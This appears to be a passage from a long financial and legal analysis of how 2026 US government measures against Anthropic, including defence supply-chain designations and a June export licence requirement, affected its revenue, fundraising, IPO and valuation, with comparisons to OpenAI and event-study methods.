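Losing private customers could do Anthropic far more damage. *Anthropic takes US government to court*, in The Times of India, quotes at length a declaration by Krishna Rao, the company's chief financial officer, who based his estimates on how customers might interpret the government's actions. If they stopped using Claude only in their work for the Department, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk. If they feared losing federal contracts over any dealings with Anthropic, the losses would be much larger. Defence contractors and others that depend on the Department might then cut their spending on Claude by 50% to 100%. Rao's team weighted customers by how likely they were to take the broader view and concluded that Anthropic could lose "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

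Anthropic (2026) told customers as early as 27 February that the broader view was wrong. This is consistent with Rao, because a cautious customer may leave even when the law allows it to stay. But Anthropic's public reassurances weakened its case. The D.C. Circuit cited them in April when it found that the harm was primarily financial, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

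Rao also said that, over the weekend after the posts by Trump and Hegseth, a major investor told him the Department had contacted several of its portfolio companies about their use of Claude. Another investor sent him a market analysis that called the designation a "sanction" and claimed that federal contractors could not do business with Anthropic. Even without a valid order, a question from the Department, their largest customer, could be enough to frighten the portfolio companies.

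Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, gave the most specific evidence:

- A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had expected more than $100 million in sales from that work.
- Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million in total were disrupted.
- Another customer paused a $15 million contract.
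- A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract and gave the Pentagon dispute as its reason.

These contracts and talks add up to about $300 million if none overlap. Paused contracts and disrupted talks can resume, so the only clear losses were the Food and Drug Administration work and the $5 million cut. Banks and a medicines regulator have little to do with defence, so concern had spread well beyond military contractors. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the risks of being associated with it.

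Some evidence of the measures' commercial effects came from outside Anthropic. The trade associations told Judge Lin that the measures had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. S&P Global reported that Microsoft, which had built Anthropic's products into services for the Pentagon, complained of urgent compliance costs. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that, before the March injunction, defence contractors had begun to reassess their reliance on Claude and many wanted to end it.

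### How the forecasts compare with revenue

The government disputed that these losses justified emergency relief. On 19 March the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic "has no right to contract with the Department", according to MLex's *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says* (2026). That is a good answer to the loss of defence sales, but not to a bank's decision to spend less on Claude. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" but refused to suspend the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

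In California, the government pointed to Anthropic's rising valuation but did not rebut Rao's estimate of the losses if the measures took full effect. Judge Lin relied on that estimate when she granted the permanent injunction.

Israel National News later reported that Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, revenue for the year would be about $50 billion. The table compares the executives' forecasts with that total, assuming that "hundreds of millions" means $300 million to $900 million and "multiple billions" means $2 billion to $5 billion.

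| Revenue at risk | Amount | What would have to happen | Share of $50 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million a year | The Department stops buying | At least 0.3% |
| All public-sector sales | More than $500 million a year | Defence contractors cut ties too | At least 1% |
| Rao's narrow case | $300 million to $900 million | Customers drop Claude only from work for the Department | 0.6% to 1.8% |
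| Rao's broad case | $2 billion to $5 billion | Many customers avoid Anthropic altogether | 4% to 10% |

The broad case looked much worse in March. Bloomberg estimated that the $200 million contract was about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which implies revenue of about $20 billion a year. A loss of $2 billion to $5 billion would have been 10% to 25% of that. Anthropic has since grown, so the same loss would now matter less.

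The broad case was also never fully tested. Rao had assumed that the President's order and Hegseth's ban would continue, but Judge Lin suspended both after four weeks. The section 4713 designation stayed in force, so Rao's narrow case is a fairer comparison with the results.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled just after the designation, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.5 billion in the second. It might have grown even faster without the dispute, so the company may still have lost some revenue. But a developer that is short of computing capacity can often resell what a departing customer stops using. Anthropic linked its growth to capacity it had bought earlier, which suggests that reselling capacity may have reduced any losses.

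### Revenue lost while a model is offline

Lost sales are easier to estimate when the government's action forces a product off the market, as it did in June. The estimate starts with Anthropic's daily revenue at the time. Third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion was 47% higher than in the previous quarter, so second-quarter revenue was about $11.5 billion, or $127 million a day.

If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have brought in 10% of Anthropic's reported revenue, their withdrawal would have cost $12.7 million a day, or about $0.23 billion over 18 days. At 30%, the loss would be nearly $0.7 billion. Both percentages are assumptions, because the reported revenue covers all of Anthropic's models together. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so nobody could yet have known how much it would normally earn.

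The calculation also assumes that customers bought nothing instead. But many could switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed online, so the company would have kept some of the money.

A loss of $0.23 billion is 2% of second-quarter revenue, but it would have reduced profit by a larger percentage. Anthropic warned in its S-1, according to NDTV Profit, that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company still has to pay for most of its chips and data centres when a model is offline. If it saved nothing during the shutdown, the lost revenue would equal nearly a quarter of its second-quarter operating profit of about $1 billion.

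Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its cash and make it more likely to default under its financing agreements. An eighteen-day shutdown would not bring a company with more than $100 billion in cash close to default, but one lasting many months could, especially if it affected several models.

### Foreign customers

The June withdrawal also gave foreign customers reason to worry about another. A German hospital that builds its records system on Fable 5 can negotiate reliable service with Anthropic, but it has no influence over the US Commerce Department. It might therefore keep a second supplier ready or choose a model it can run on its own computers.

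David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, predicted in Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might gradually move to models built in their own countries. He also expected Anthropic and the administration to settle within 48 hours and clash again six weeks later. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and in late October Anthropic still described their return only as a risk. His prediction about foreign customers is plausible. Anthropic's total revenue rose by 47% in the quarter after the shutdown, but growth could have been weaker abroad.

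Customers can also stay but ask for better terms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic expected the Pentagon dispute might lead customers to delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra contractual protections. A foreign bank might, for instance, want the right to leave without penalty if a government order interrupts its service. Such a clause costs Anthropic nothing while the service runs, but it makes future revenue less certain, and Anthropic has already promised to pay for computing capacity years ahead.

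### Investors that are also suppliers or contractors

Read literally, Hegseth's ban would have made Amazon and Google choose between their business with the US military and all their dealings with Anthropic. Because they are Anthropic's investors, suppliers and resellers, either company could have cut off money, chips and customers at the same time, whereas an ordinary shareholder who loses confidence can only stop investing.

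Venture capital funds faced a milder version of the same conflict. A fund might own shares in both Anthropic and a drone manufacturer that depended on the Department. If officials asked the manufacturer about its use of Claude, the fund's support for Anthropic could look like a danger to the manufacturer.

Investors tried to end the dispute. In early March, Amazon's Andy Jassy met Amodei, and the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors about a possible solution, according to Fortune. Some investors disliked Amodei's hard line. The investors' efforts suggest that they took the threat seriously and would rather protect their investment than abandon it.

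Investors that also supply Anthropic have a further reason to stay invested, because Anthropic has promised them large payments for computing power and can make those payments only if it keeps growing. Rao told the court that Anthropic had bought much of its computing infrastructure through long-term financing, which works only if its partners believe they will be repaid. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several chip companies still invested more when Anthropic listed its shares in November.

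The government could also challenge these arrangements directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic listed possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom among its risks. An antitrust case could force changes to the deals that supply Anthropic's money and computing power, which neither the designations nor the licence requirement could do.

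### The return investors ask for political risk

Even investors who understood the limits of the designation might want a higher return because of it. Rao told the court that the designation and the public attacks could weaken Anthropic's ability to raise money. By then, the company had earned just over $5 billion in total from commercial sales and raised more than $60 billion from investors. He described a possible spiral in which the loss of customers deters investors, and more customers leave because the company seems to be struggling for money. Anthropic would then be unable to buy enough computing power to keep up with its rivals, and he thought the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse".

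Rao's spiral is possible, but only a visible loss of customers or funding would start it. The same process can also help a company, since rapid growth attracts investors, whose money pays for the computing power that supports more growth.

Anthropic repeated the concern in the S-1, warning of possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February and March measures. A loss is material if it is large enough to matter to an investor. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of revenue, so Anthropic was probably thinking of its private customers as well.

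Anthropic also warned that the political environment, its dealings with policymakers and its public positions on AI regulation and safety could expose it to "disproportionate regulatory action". The company said the government might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in contract awards and staff visa decisions, while competitors in a similar position might not face the same treatment. It still expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

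Most companies warn investors about changes in government policy. SpaceX warned in its filing that it could lose government business if its relations with federal agencies worsened. Mint noted that Anthropic's warning was broader, because it covered the effect of the government's attitude on private customers and partners. Anthropic's warning is also more credible than most because it describes things that had already happened to the company once, though it gives no probability that they will happen again.

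A simple formula shows how much a small change in investors' confidence can matter. If a company's cash flow grows at a constant rate forever, then

value = cash flow / (r − g)

where *cash flow* is next year's, *r* is the yearly return investors require and *g* is the yearly growth rate. Suppose that *r* is 12% and *g* is 8%. Each dollar of next year's cash flow is then worth 1 / 0.04, or $25. If political risk raises *r* to 12.5%, the same dollar is worth 1 / 0.045, or about $22.20. The company has lost 11% of its value although its sales have not changed.

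All three rates are assumptions, and no company can grow by 8% forever. With growth of 4%, the same half-point increase in *r* would reduce the value by only 6%. But the higher growth rate reflects the fact that Anthropic's investors are paying mostly for profits they expect many years from now, and a change in the required return affects the value of distant profits the most.

In the funding round of spring 2026, investors valued Anthropic at about $900 billion before they added $65 billion of new money. The 11% fall in the example would take about $100 billion off that value, over 400 times the assumed loss from the June shutdown. Most of this would be a loss on paper, since Anthropic pays no one when its valuation falls. The real cost would come when it sold shares, because existing owners would have to give up 7.5% of the company instead of 6.7% to raise the same $65 billion. The extra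 shares would be worth nearly $7 billion, about 30 times the assumed loss from the shutdown.

The difference arises because the shutdown happened once, while a higher required return reduces the value of every future year's profit. The company would also lose 11% of its value if investors kept *r* at 12% but lowered their growth forecast to 7.5% because foreign customers were leaving. The shutdown could therefore do far more harm by changing what customers and investors expect than through 18 days of lost sales.

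It is less clear whether political risk should raise *r* at all. In standard finance theory, investors need no extra return for a risk they can spread across many different shares, and a dispute between one company and the government is largely that kind of risk. They should instead expect lower profits from that company, which can reduce its share price just as much. With the same 12% and 8%, a chance of slightly under 0.5% a year that the government destroys the business would cut its value by the same 11%.

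The government did little in March to reduce this uncertainty. At an early hearing, Anthropic's lawyer asked the government to promise no further retaliatory action before the judge heard the injunction request. The Justice Department's lawyer, James Harlow, replied, "I'm not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

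### What could offset the harm

Some customers may have bought more from Anthropic because they admired its refusal or thought the government had treated it unfairly. Investors may also have taken the government's actions as evidence that the models were good. Hegseth had praised Claude's capabilities while threatening the company, and Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it considered them powerful enough to be dangerous. The revenue figures would not show either effect separately.

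Confidence in the courts could also reassure investors, who have much less to fear from an unlawful order if they expect a judge to suspend it within weeks. The March injunction supported that expectation, but the D.C. Circuit's deference to Hegseth in September weakened it. Courts offer even less reassurance about export controls, since Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

Better relations with officials can also reduce the risk. Anthropic called Amodei's April talks with senior White House officials productive, and he had dinner with Trump in late September. But an investor who relies on this has to trust that the relationship will last, and it had already collapsed once that year.

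Finally, investors who choose OpenAI over Anthropic still face the risk of government action. Linthicum thought the June order would make OpenAI hesitate before releasing its next model, and two weeks later the company limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. If investors think every American developer faces the same danger, Anthropic may be at little disadvantage to its rivals, but all of them could pay more for capital.

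## What Anthropic raised before and after the government acted

Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion since its founding in 2021 when Krishna Rao gave evidence in March 2026. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts the total at $141.1 billion by the end of June. The share offering in November added about $118 billion. Anthropic raised roughly three times as much in the nine months after the designations as in the five years before them.

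In August the government cited Anthropic's rising valuation as a reason to refuse a permanent injunction, while Judge Lin attributed the rise to her March injunction. Knowing which measures were in force each time investors paid helps in judging between these positions.

### The funding rounds and the government's actions

On 12 February Anthropic announced its Series G, a $30 billion round at a valuation of $380 billion. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, and the American investment firm Coatue led the round. The $65 billion round of 28 May was the Series H. Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists Altimeter, Amazon, Baillie Gifford and Brookfield among the investors in its largest part. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent the securities regulator a confidential draft of its S-1.

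Anthropic's run-rate revenue, a recent month's sales projected over a year, rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the end of May, according to Particle News. It reached $81 billion on 31 October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to a Reuters report that HeadTopics reposted as *Anthropic raises US$81.3 billion in record IPO*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Amount raised | Valuation | Main investors | Run-rate revenue |
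| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 February | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | About $14 billion |
| 27 February to 4 March | *Posts by Trump and Hegseth, then both designations* | | | | |
| 26 March | *Injunction against the posts and the section 3252 designation* | | | | |
| 28 May | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Amazon, Baillie Gifford, Brookfield | About $47 billion |
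| 1 June | Confidential draft S-1 | None | Not set | None | About $47 billion |
| 12 to 30 June | *Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* | | | | |
| 27 August | *California court rules for Anthropic* | | | | |
| 25 September | *D.C. Circuit upholds the section 4713 designation* | | | | $71 billion (30 September) |
| 26 October | Public S-1 | None | Not set; $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion expected | None | |
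| 18 November | Public offering and private placement | $107.3 billion, before an extra $12.2 billion | About $1.5 trillion, fully diluted | Public investors; Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD | $81 billion (31 October) |

Anthropic announced each of its private rounds 15 days before the government acted against the company. The harshest measures were in force for four weeks before the March injunction and for 18 days in June. Anthropic did not have to ask investors for money during either period because it had plenty of new cash. The May round came two months after the injunction, which is consistent with Judge Lin's explanation.

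The section 4713 designation, by contrast, took effect in March and was still in force in November, so Anthropic raised all the money from the Series H and the offering while the Defense Department formally considered it a supply-chain risk. Investors clearly did not see that designation alone as a reason to stay away. It is much harder to say how they would have treated a permanent ban on doing business with Anthropic or a six-month shutdown.

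The June licence requirement could also have delayed the listing, since Commerce sent its letter eleven days after Anthropic's confidential filing. Anthropic published its S-1 almost five months after that filing, but there is no original schedule against which to measure a delay. In its June announcement, Anthropic gave no target date and said only that the offering would depend on the regulator's review, market conditions and other factors.

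### Debt and computing deals

Anthropic also borrowed heavily. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion in notes from the chip company Broadcom to cover Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic drew the full amount at once and repaid nothing, it would owe about $46 billion after a year and $65 billion after five.

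Part of that 9% might be a charge for political risk, but a lender to Anthropic also has to consider that chips lose value quickly and that the company has only just begun to make operating profits. Without a similar loan from before February, nobody can tell how much of the rate comes from the dispute.

Some lenders relied on Broadcom's credit rather than Anthropic's. A separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, put that company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Because Broadcom has to pay if Anthropic does not, those lenders have less reason to worry about what the government does to Anthropic, and their willingness to lend is weak evidence of how they saw the dispute.

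The investors' terms could matter more in a future dispute. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If a government order kept Anthropic's models offline long enough for the company to miss a target, Google might be able to withhold money when Anthropic needed it. Amazon's agreement limits its stake to 12%. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), Amazon still had $15 billion left to provide at the end of July under a funding facility that expires 30 months after a "liquidity event" such as a listing.

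Computing suppliers made long commitments to Anthropic during the same months:

- **Amazon:** The ten-year agreement of April 2026 commits Anthropic to at least $110 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).
- **SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business:** Anthropic agreed between May and October to spend up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running.
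- **All suppliers together:** Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives commitments of more than $70 billion over the next 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045.

A supplier that builds a data centre for one customer takes a risk on that customer's future, much as a lender does. These suppliers were evidently willing to take that risk after the designations. They also had chips and capacity to sell, and Anthropic was one of the few buyers that could use so much.

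### The November offering

The S-1 that Anthropic published on 26 October left the price and number of shares blank. In November the company proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised at most $64 billion. On 18 November it set the price at $83 and the number of shares at 980 million, raising $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic sold 956 million of the shares, and its seven co-founders sold the rest.

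The banks running the offering had the usual option to buy extra shares at the same price. They used it in full, so the offering closed at 1.127 billion shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. That brought the public offering to about $93.5 billion, the largest on record. The previous record was SpaceX's June offering, which raised $85.7 billion including its extra shares.

Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares to selected investors in a private placement at $83 a share. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* lists Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD and Nvidia as buyers, with Nvidia taking $10 billion. Israel National News adds Broadcom and Amazon. Some of that money will return to these companies as payment for chips and computing power, so their investment is weaker evidence of confidence than the public offering, which would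 have broken the record without their money.

Public demand was strong, with investors ordering nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic had offered. That figure exaggerates what they wanted, because investors who expect to get only a fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's bankers told investors existing backers would get priority, and that up to 20% of the shares went to individual investors. Some professional investors probably wanted the shares because they expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq 100 and other indexes soon, and funds that track an index have to buy its members regardless of political risk.

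Investors also accepted very little control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share held by a company the co-founders own carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. Investors worried about another clash with the government might have asked for more say in how the founders handle one, but Anthropic sold its shares without offering that.

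#### The first weeks of trading

The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and briefly reached $115. They closed at about $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to the financial news site The Paypers (2026). Anthropic would have raised about $20 billion more if it had sold all its new shares, including those in the placement, at that closing price.

That gap is one measure of what capital cost Anthropic, because new investors often get a discount for buying shares that have never traded. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that SpaceX shares rose 19% on their first day. Anthropic's discount was therefore roughly in line with that of SpaceX, the year's other giant listing, which had not been through a comparable dispute.

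The price then fell. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Now Trading as ANT* (2026) put it at about $78 three trading days after the debut, below the offer price, though that figure may have been in euros. By the end of the following week it had recovered to $91.88. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) put it at $98.85 on 30 November, and its *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* put it at $121.04 on 3 December. Other AI shares were recovering too.

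The shares rose even though Amodei had postponed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The delay is more than twice as long as the June shutdown. Investors may accept a delay more readily when the company chooses it and keeps selling its existing products.

### Why reports give different valuations

At $83 a share, some reports valued Anthropic at $1.1 trillion and others at $1.5 trillion. Both are right, because they count different shares. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) gives the numbers:

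- about 13.20 billion shares outstanding after the offering;
- 1.77 billion options, which let employees buy shares cheaply;
- 1.07 billion shares promised to employees who have not yet qualified for them;
- 2.05 billion shares reserved for future grants.

Counting only the first group gives a valuation of $1.1 trillion. All four groups total 18.09 billion shares, which gives the fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion. That figure is on the high side because it includes reserved shares that nobody has received. Without them, it would be about $1.33 trillion.

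| Price per share | Value of outstanding shares | Fully diluted valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $70 to $78 (first price range) | $0.92 to $1.03 trillion | $1.27 to $1.41 trillion |
| $83 (offer price) | $1.10 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| $97.17 (first close) | $1.28 trillion | $1.76 trillion |
| $115 (first-day high) | $1.52 trillion | $2.08 trillion |
| $121.04 (3 December) | $1.60 trillion | $2.19 trillion |

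The table uses the share counts above for every price and leaves out the banks' extra shares, which add about 1%. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding on the first day, but the market value it gave, $1.27 trillion at $96 a share, also implies about 13.2 billion shares. The lower number probably covers only one class of share.

The same problem affects comparisons with May. Series H investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, so the $965 billion valuation implies about 16.4 billion shares. That count must have included options and similar rights, so the valuation should be compared with $1.5 trillion. Comparing it with $1.1 trillion would make Anthropic's gain look like 14%. The price per share, which avoids the problem, rose by 41%.

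### What moved investors' estimates in October and November

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell by as much as 45% in about a month. The Paypers reports that in early October prospective buyers thought a fair value might be as high as $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances later that month. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4% on 5 November, and discussions moved to $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion, with some investors considering $1.1 trillion. Part of the spread may come from differences in which shares the estimates count, which the reports do not always specify.

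Anthropic's third-quarter results are an obvious reason for the first drop. Revenue rose 47%, much more slowly than in the spring, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The commentator thezvi blamed the slowdown partly on disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI, and noted that prediction market prices implied that the revenue news had lowered Anthropic's value by only about 4%.

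The June shutdown can't have reduced third-quarter sales directly, because Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, the first day of that quarter. The shutdown could have contributed indirectly to the slower growth if customers signed smaller contracts afterwards, but neither the company nor these reports gave that as the cause.

The second drop came from the market as a whole. Investors were worried about the price of AI shares and the cost of data centres, and Jensen Huang suddenly resigned as head of Nvidia. The Nasdaq 100 lost another 4.4% in the week of the offering, but strong orders let Anthropic set a price above its range.

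The timing also counts against government action as the main cause of the fall in investors' estimates. The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation on 25 September, and the estimates peaked a few days later. On 2 October, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported the prospectus's warning about government action. Investors knew about both when they were still discussing $2 trillion. They may already have priced in the risk, in which case their estimates would otherwise have been higher. But nothing new from the courts or the Commerce Department explains the later fall of $500 billion or more.

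Estimates of Anthropic's value varied so widely that a modest political discount would be very hard to detect. In October the research firm New Constructs said the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, Constantin reported. That is less than a tenth of the highest estimate.

### Reactions on the dates of government action

An event study would be the usual way to measure how investors reacted to a government decision. It estimates how far a share normally moves when the market moves, and treats the rest of that day's change as the effect of the news. If a share that normally falls 1.5% when the index falls 1% instead falls 4%, the study attributes the extra 2.5 percentage points to the news.

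Anthropic's own shares had no stock-market price until 19 November, so no one can do this for them on 27 February, 26 March, 12 June, 30 June, 27 August or 25 September. The three partial substitutes all have serious problems.

Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are Anthropic shareholders whose own shares are priced daily, but Anthropic is a small part of either company's value. If the February posts had cut Anthropic's value by 10%, or $38 billion, and Amazon had owned 12% of Anthropic, the most its agreement now allows, Amazon would have lost $4.6 billion. Amazon was worth more than $2 trillion, so its shares should have fallen by about 0.2%, well within an ordinary day's movement. The same assumptions for June give a loss of about $12 billion, or roughly 0.5% of Amazon's value.

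The timing of the news also makes its effect on share prices harder to isolate. Trump posted 13 minutes before the New York market closed on a Friday, and Hegseth posted after the close. By Monday the Iran war had begun and was moving share prices. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June also arrived on a Friday evening.

Amazon's accounts are no better a guide to the shutdown's effect on Anthropic's value. They show a $50.5 billion gain on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter, which included most of the June shutdown. But accountants rely heavily on the price of the latest funding round, and Anthropic had set that price in May, before the shutdown.

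Investors can trade some private companies' shares through marketplaces such as Forge. Few of these shares change hands, buyers often pay extra fees, and the company can restrict sales. A quoted price may be weeks old when news of government action arrives, and a drop might mean only that one seller needed cash.

Prediction markets react quickly, as they did to the third-quarter revenue. Their prices also depend on guesses about related questions, such as when Anthropic would list and how the banks would count its shares.

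Investors' actions and statements are informative but less precise. In March, several were worried enough to seek a settlement between Amodei and the Department, while the fund manager Russell dismissed the dispute as a matter of one contract. By November, venture funds that already owned Anthropic shares, including Bessemer, Menlo and Accel, planned to buy more, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Freedom Bunker. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors told Moran that he and many other investors expected Anthropic to "garner a large slice of the opportunity" in AI. Investors who own shares in a company, or hope to, have an interest in sounding confident about it in public.

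Now that the shares trade daily, the effect of the next government decision will be easier to study. The D.C. Circuit's decision on a rehearing would be the first fairly clean test if the court announces it during market hours on a day with no other large AI news.

### Whether the government deterred investors

Anthropic had better access to capital in November than in February by every part of the definition. It raised more money, at a higher valuation and on terms that left the founders in control, and it listed in the week it had planned. Capital also became cheaper. Its owners gave up 7.9% of the company for $30 billion in February and just under 8%, counting all the new shares, for about $118 billion in November.

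The spiral of lost customers and lost funding that Rao feared did not happen under the measures that remained in force. Those measures also allowed Anthropic's largest suppliers to invest, which Hegseth's ban might have prevented.

The government's action may still have hurt Anthropic's fundraising. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have raised if the government had left it alone. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about thirteen times the $2.5 billion of a year earlier. With sales growing that fast, its valuation could rise a great deal and still be lower than it would have been without the government's action.

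In the earlier example, a half-point rise in the required return cut a company's value by 11%. If political risk had the same effect on Anthropic, then without it the May valuation would have been about $1.08 trillion instead of $965 billion, and the offer price about $93 instead of $83. The round and the offering would have broken records either way, so an effect this large could have gone unnoticed. The $10 difference in share price is also smaller than the range in which the shares traded on their first day.

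Comparing valuation with revenue removes some of the effect of growth. In September 2025, five months before the dispute became public, Anthropic raised money at a $183 billion valuation, with run-rate revenue of just over $5 billion.

| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Just over $5 billion | About 36 |
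| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |

Investors paid less per dollar of Anthropic's revenue after the designations than before. If they had still paid 27 times revenue in May, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.28 trillion. Its actual valuation was 24% lower, a gap that someone who believes the government did serious damage could point to.

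The ratio of Anthropic's valuation to its revenue had already fallen by about a quarter between September and February, before the government acted. It fell by about as much, 24%, from February to May. Investors pay a high multiple for a young company because they expect its revenue to grow, and the multiple usually falls as revenue grows. Political risk might explain some of the 24% fall, or none of it.

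The publicity might even have raised the valuation. Any lasting discount seems to have been small enough for Anthropic's growth to outweigh it several times over. It could still have been large in dollars, since 1% of the November valuation is $15 billion.

After the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and that it was now financially stronger, Hindustan Times reported. With well over $100 billion in new cash, the company can afford to lose a contract or wait for a court to rule in any future dispute. But it can no longer settle a dispute quietly, because thousands of public shareholders will be watching the share price.

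### The comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI is the closest comparison to Anthropic, since it sells similar products to similar customers and raises money from many of the same investors. It was worth $852 billion in March 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg. The Paypers reported that by the autumn it was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before counting the new investment, which would be an increase of 47%. Anthropic's share price rose by 41% between May and November. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic, which the government had shut out of defence work, did about as well as OpenAI, which had signed an agreement with the Department.

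Anthropic's offering valued it at a lower multiple of revenue than OpenAI was seeking, which could reflect a discount for political risk. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 25 times the $50 billion in annualised revenue it told investors it had reached, while Anthropic's offering valued it at 19 times revenue. At OpenAI's multiple, Anthropic would have been worth $2 trillion. But OpenAI also projected annualised revenue of $70 billion by the end of the year, which would lower its multiple to 18 and remove the gap. The two companies may also count revenue differently, and OpenAI's valuation was a target, whereas investors actually paid $83 a share for Anthropic.

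OpenAI was also under government pressure. It limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, received an FTC demand for documents and faced questions from Senator Hawley. It also put off its own listing, which Sam Altman attributed to the need to address safety concerns, according to Business Today. If the June letter made investors nervous about every American developer, it would have lowered both companies' valuations, and comparing them would show no effect.

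The comparison with OpenAI could also overstate the harm to Anthropic. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department in the week that Hegseth excluded Anthropic, and some of Anthropic's lost customers may have moved to OpenAI. Part of any gap between the two companies would then be OpenAI's gain.

OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing for the same money. Two people told Reuters in October that OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic listed. OpenAI evidently expected the offering to absorb money it wanted, and it would have had little reason to expect that if the government had frightened investors away from Anthropic.

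### Smaller companies

Anthropic's experience is a poor guide to what would happen to a smaller developer. It had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, older models it could still sell throughout the shutdown, and the means to fight the government in two courts at once. Its investors included some of the world's largest companies, and several of them needed Anthropic to survive because it was their customer.

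A seven-month delay in funding would have been an inconvenience for Anthropic, but a smaller company could run out of money. A hypothetical start-up has $30 million in the bank, spends $5 million a month and sells access to one model. An 18-day shutdown would stop all its sales. If an investor then postponed the next funding round by seven months to see what the government did next, the start-up would run out of money after six months.

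Such a failure would also be hard to find afterwards, because investors rarely announce the rounds they turn down. A list of successful rounds therefore leaves out the companies that government action would have hurt most.

Some founders may avoid the risk by accepting the government's terms in advance. A small developer that wants defence contracts could agree to an "any lawful use" clause because its investors have seen what happened to Anthropic. It would then raise money without difficulty, and its funding record would not show the government's influence.

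## What earlier cases show about government action and investment

Earlier government actions are easier to study than those against Anthropic, whose shares were not yet publicly traded. Some affected publicly traded companies, which have daily share prices, and others affected certain industries but not similar ones. The effects range from a 1% or 2% dip in share prices to the near-destruction of an industry.

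### Two ways to measure the effect

Event studies measure the abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of shares that Malaysia's securities regulator added to an official list, uses the simplest formula:

abnormal return = return on the share − return on the market

Suppose a company's shares fall 6% on the day a ministry blacklists it, while the market falls 2%. The abnormal return is the difference, −4%. If the shares rise 1% the next day and the market rises 2%, that day's abnormal return is −1%, and the total for the two days is −5%. Adding more days includes the reactions of slower investors, but also the effects of unrelated news.

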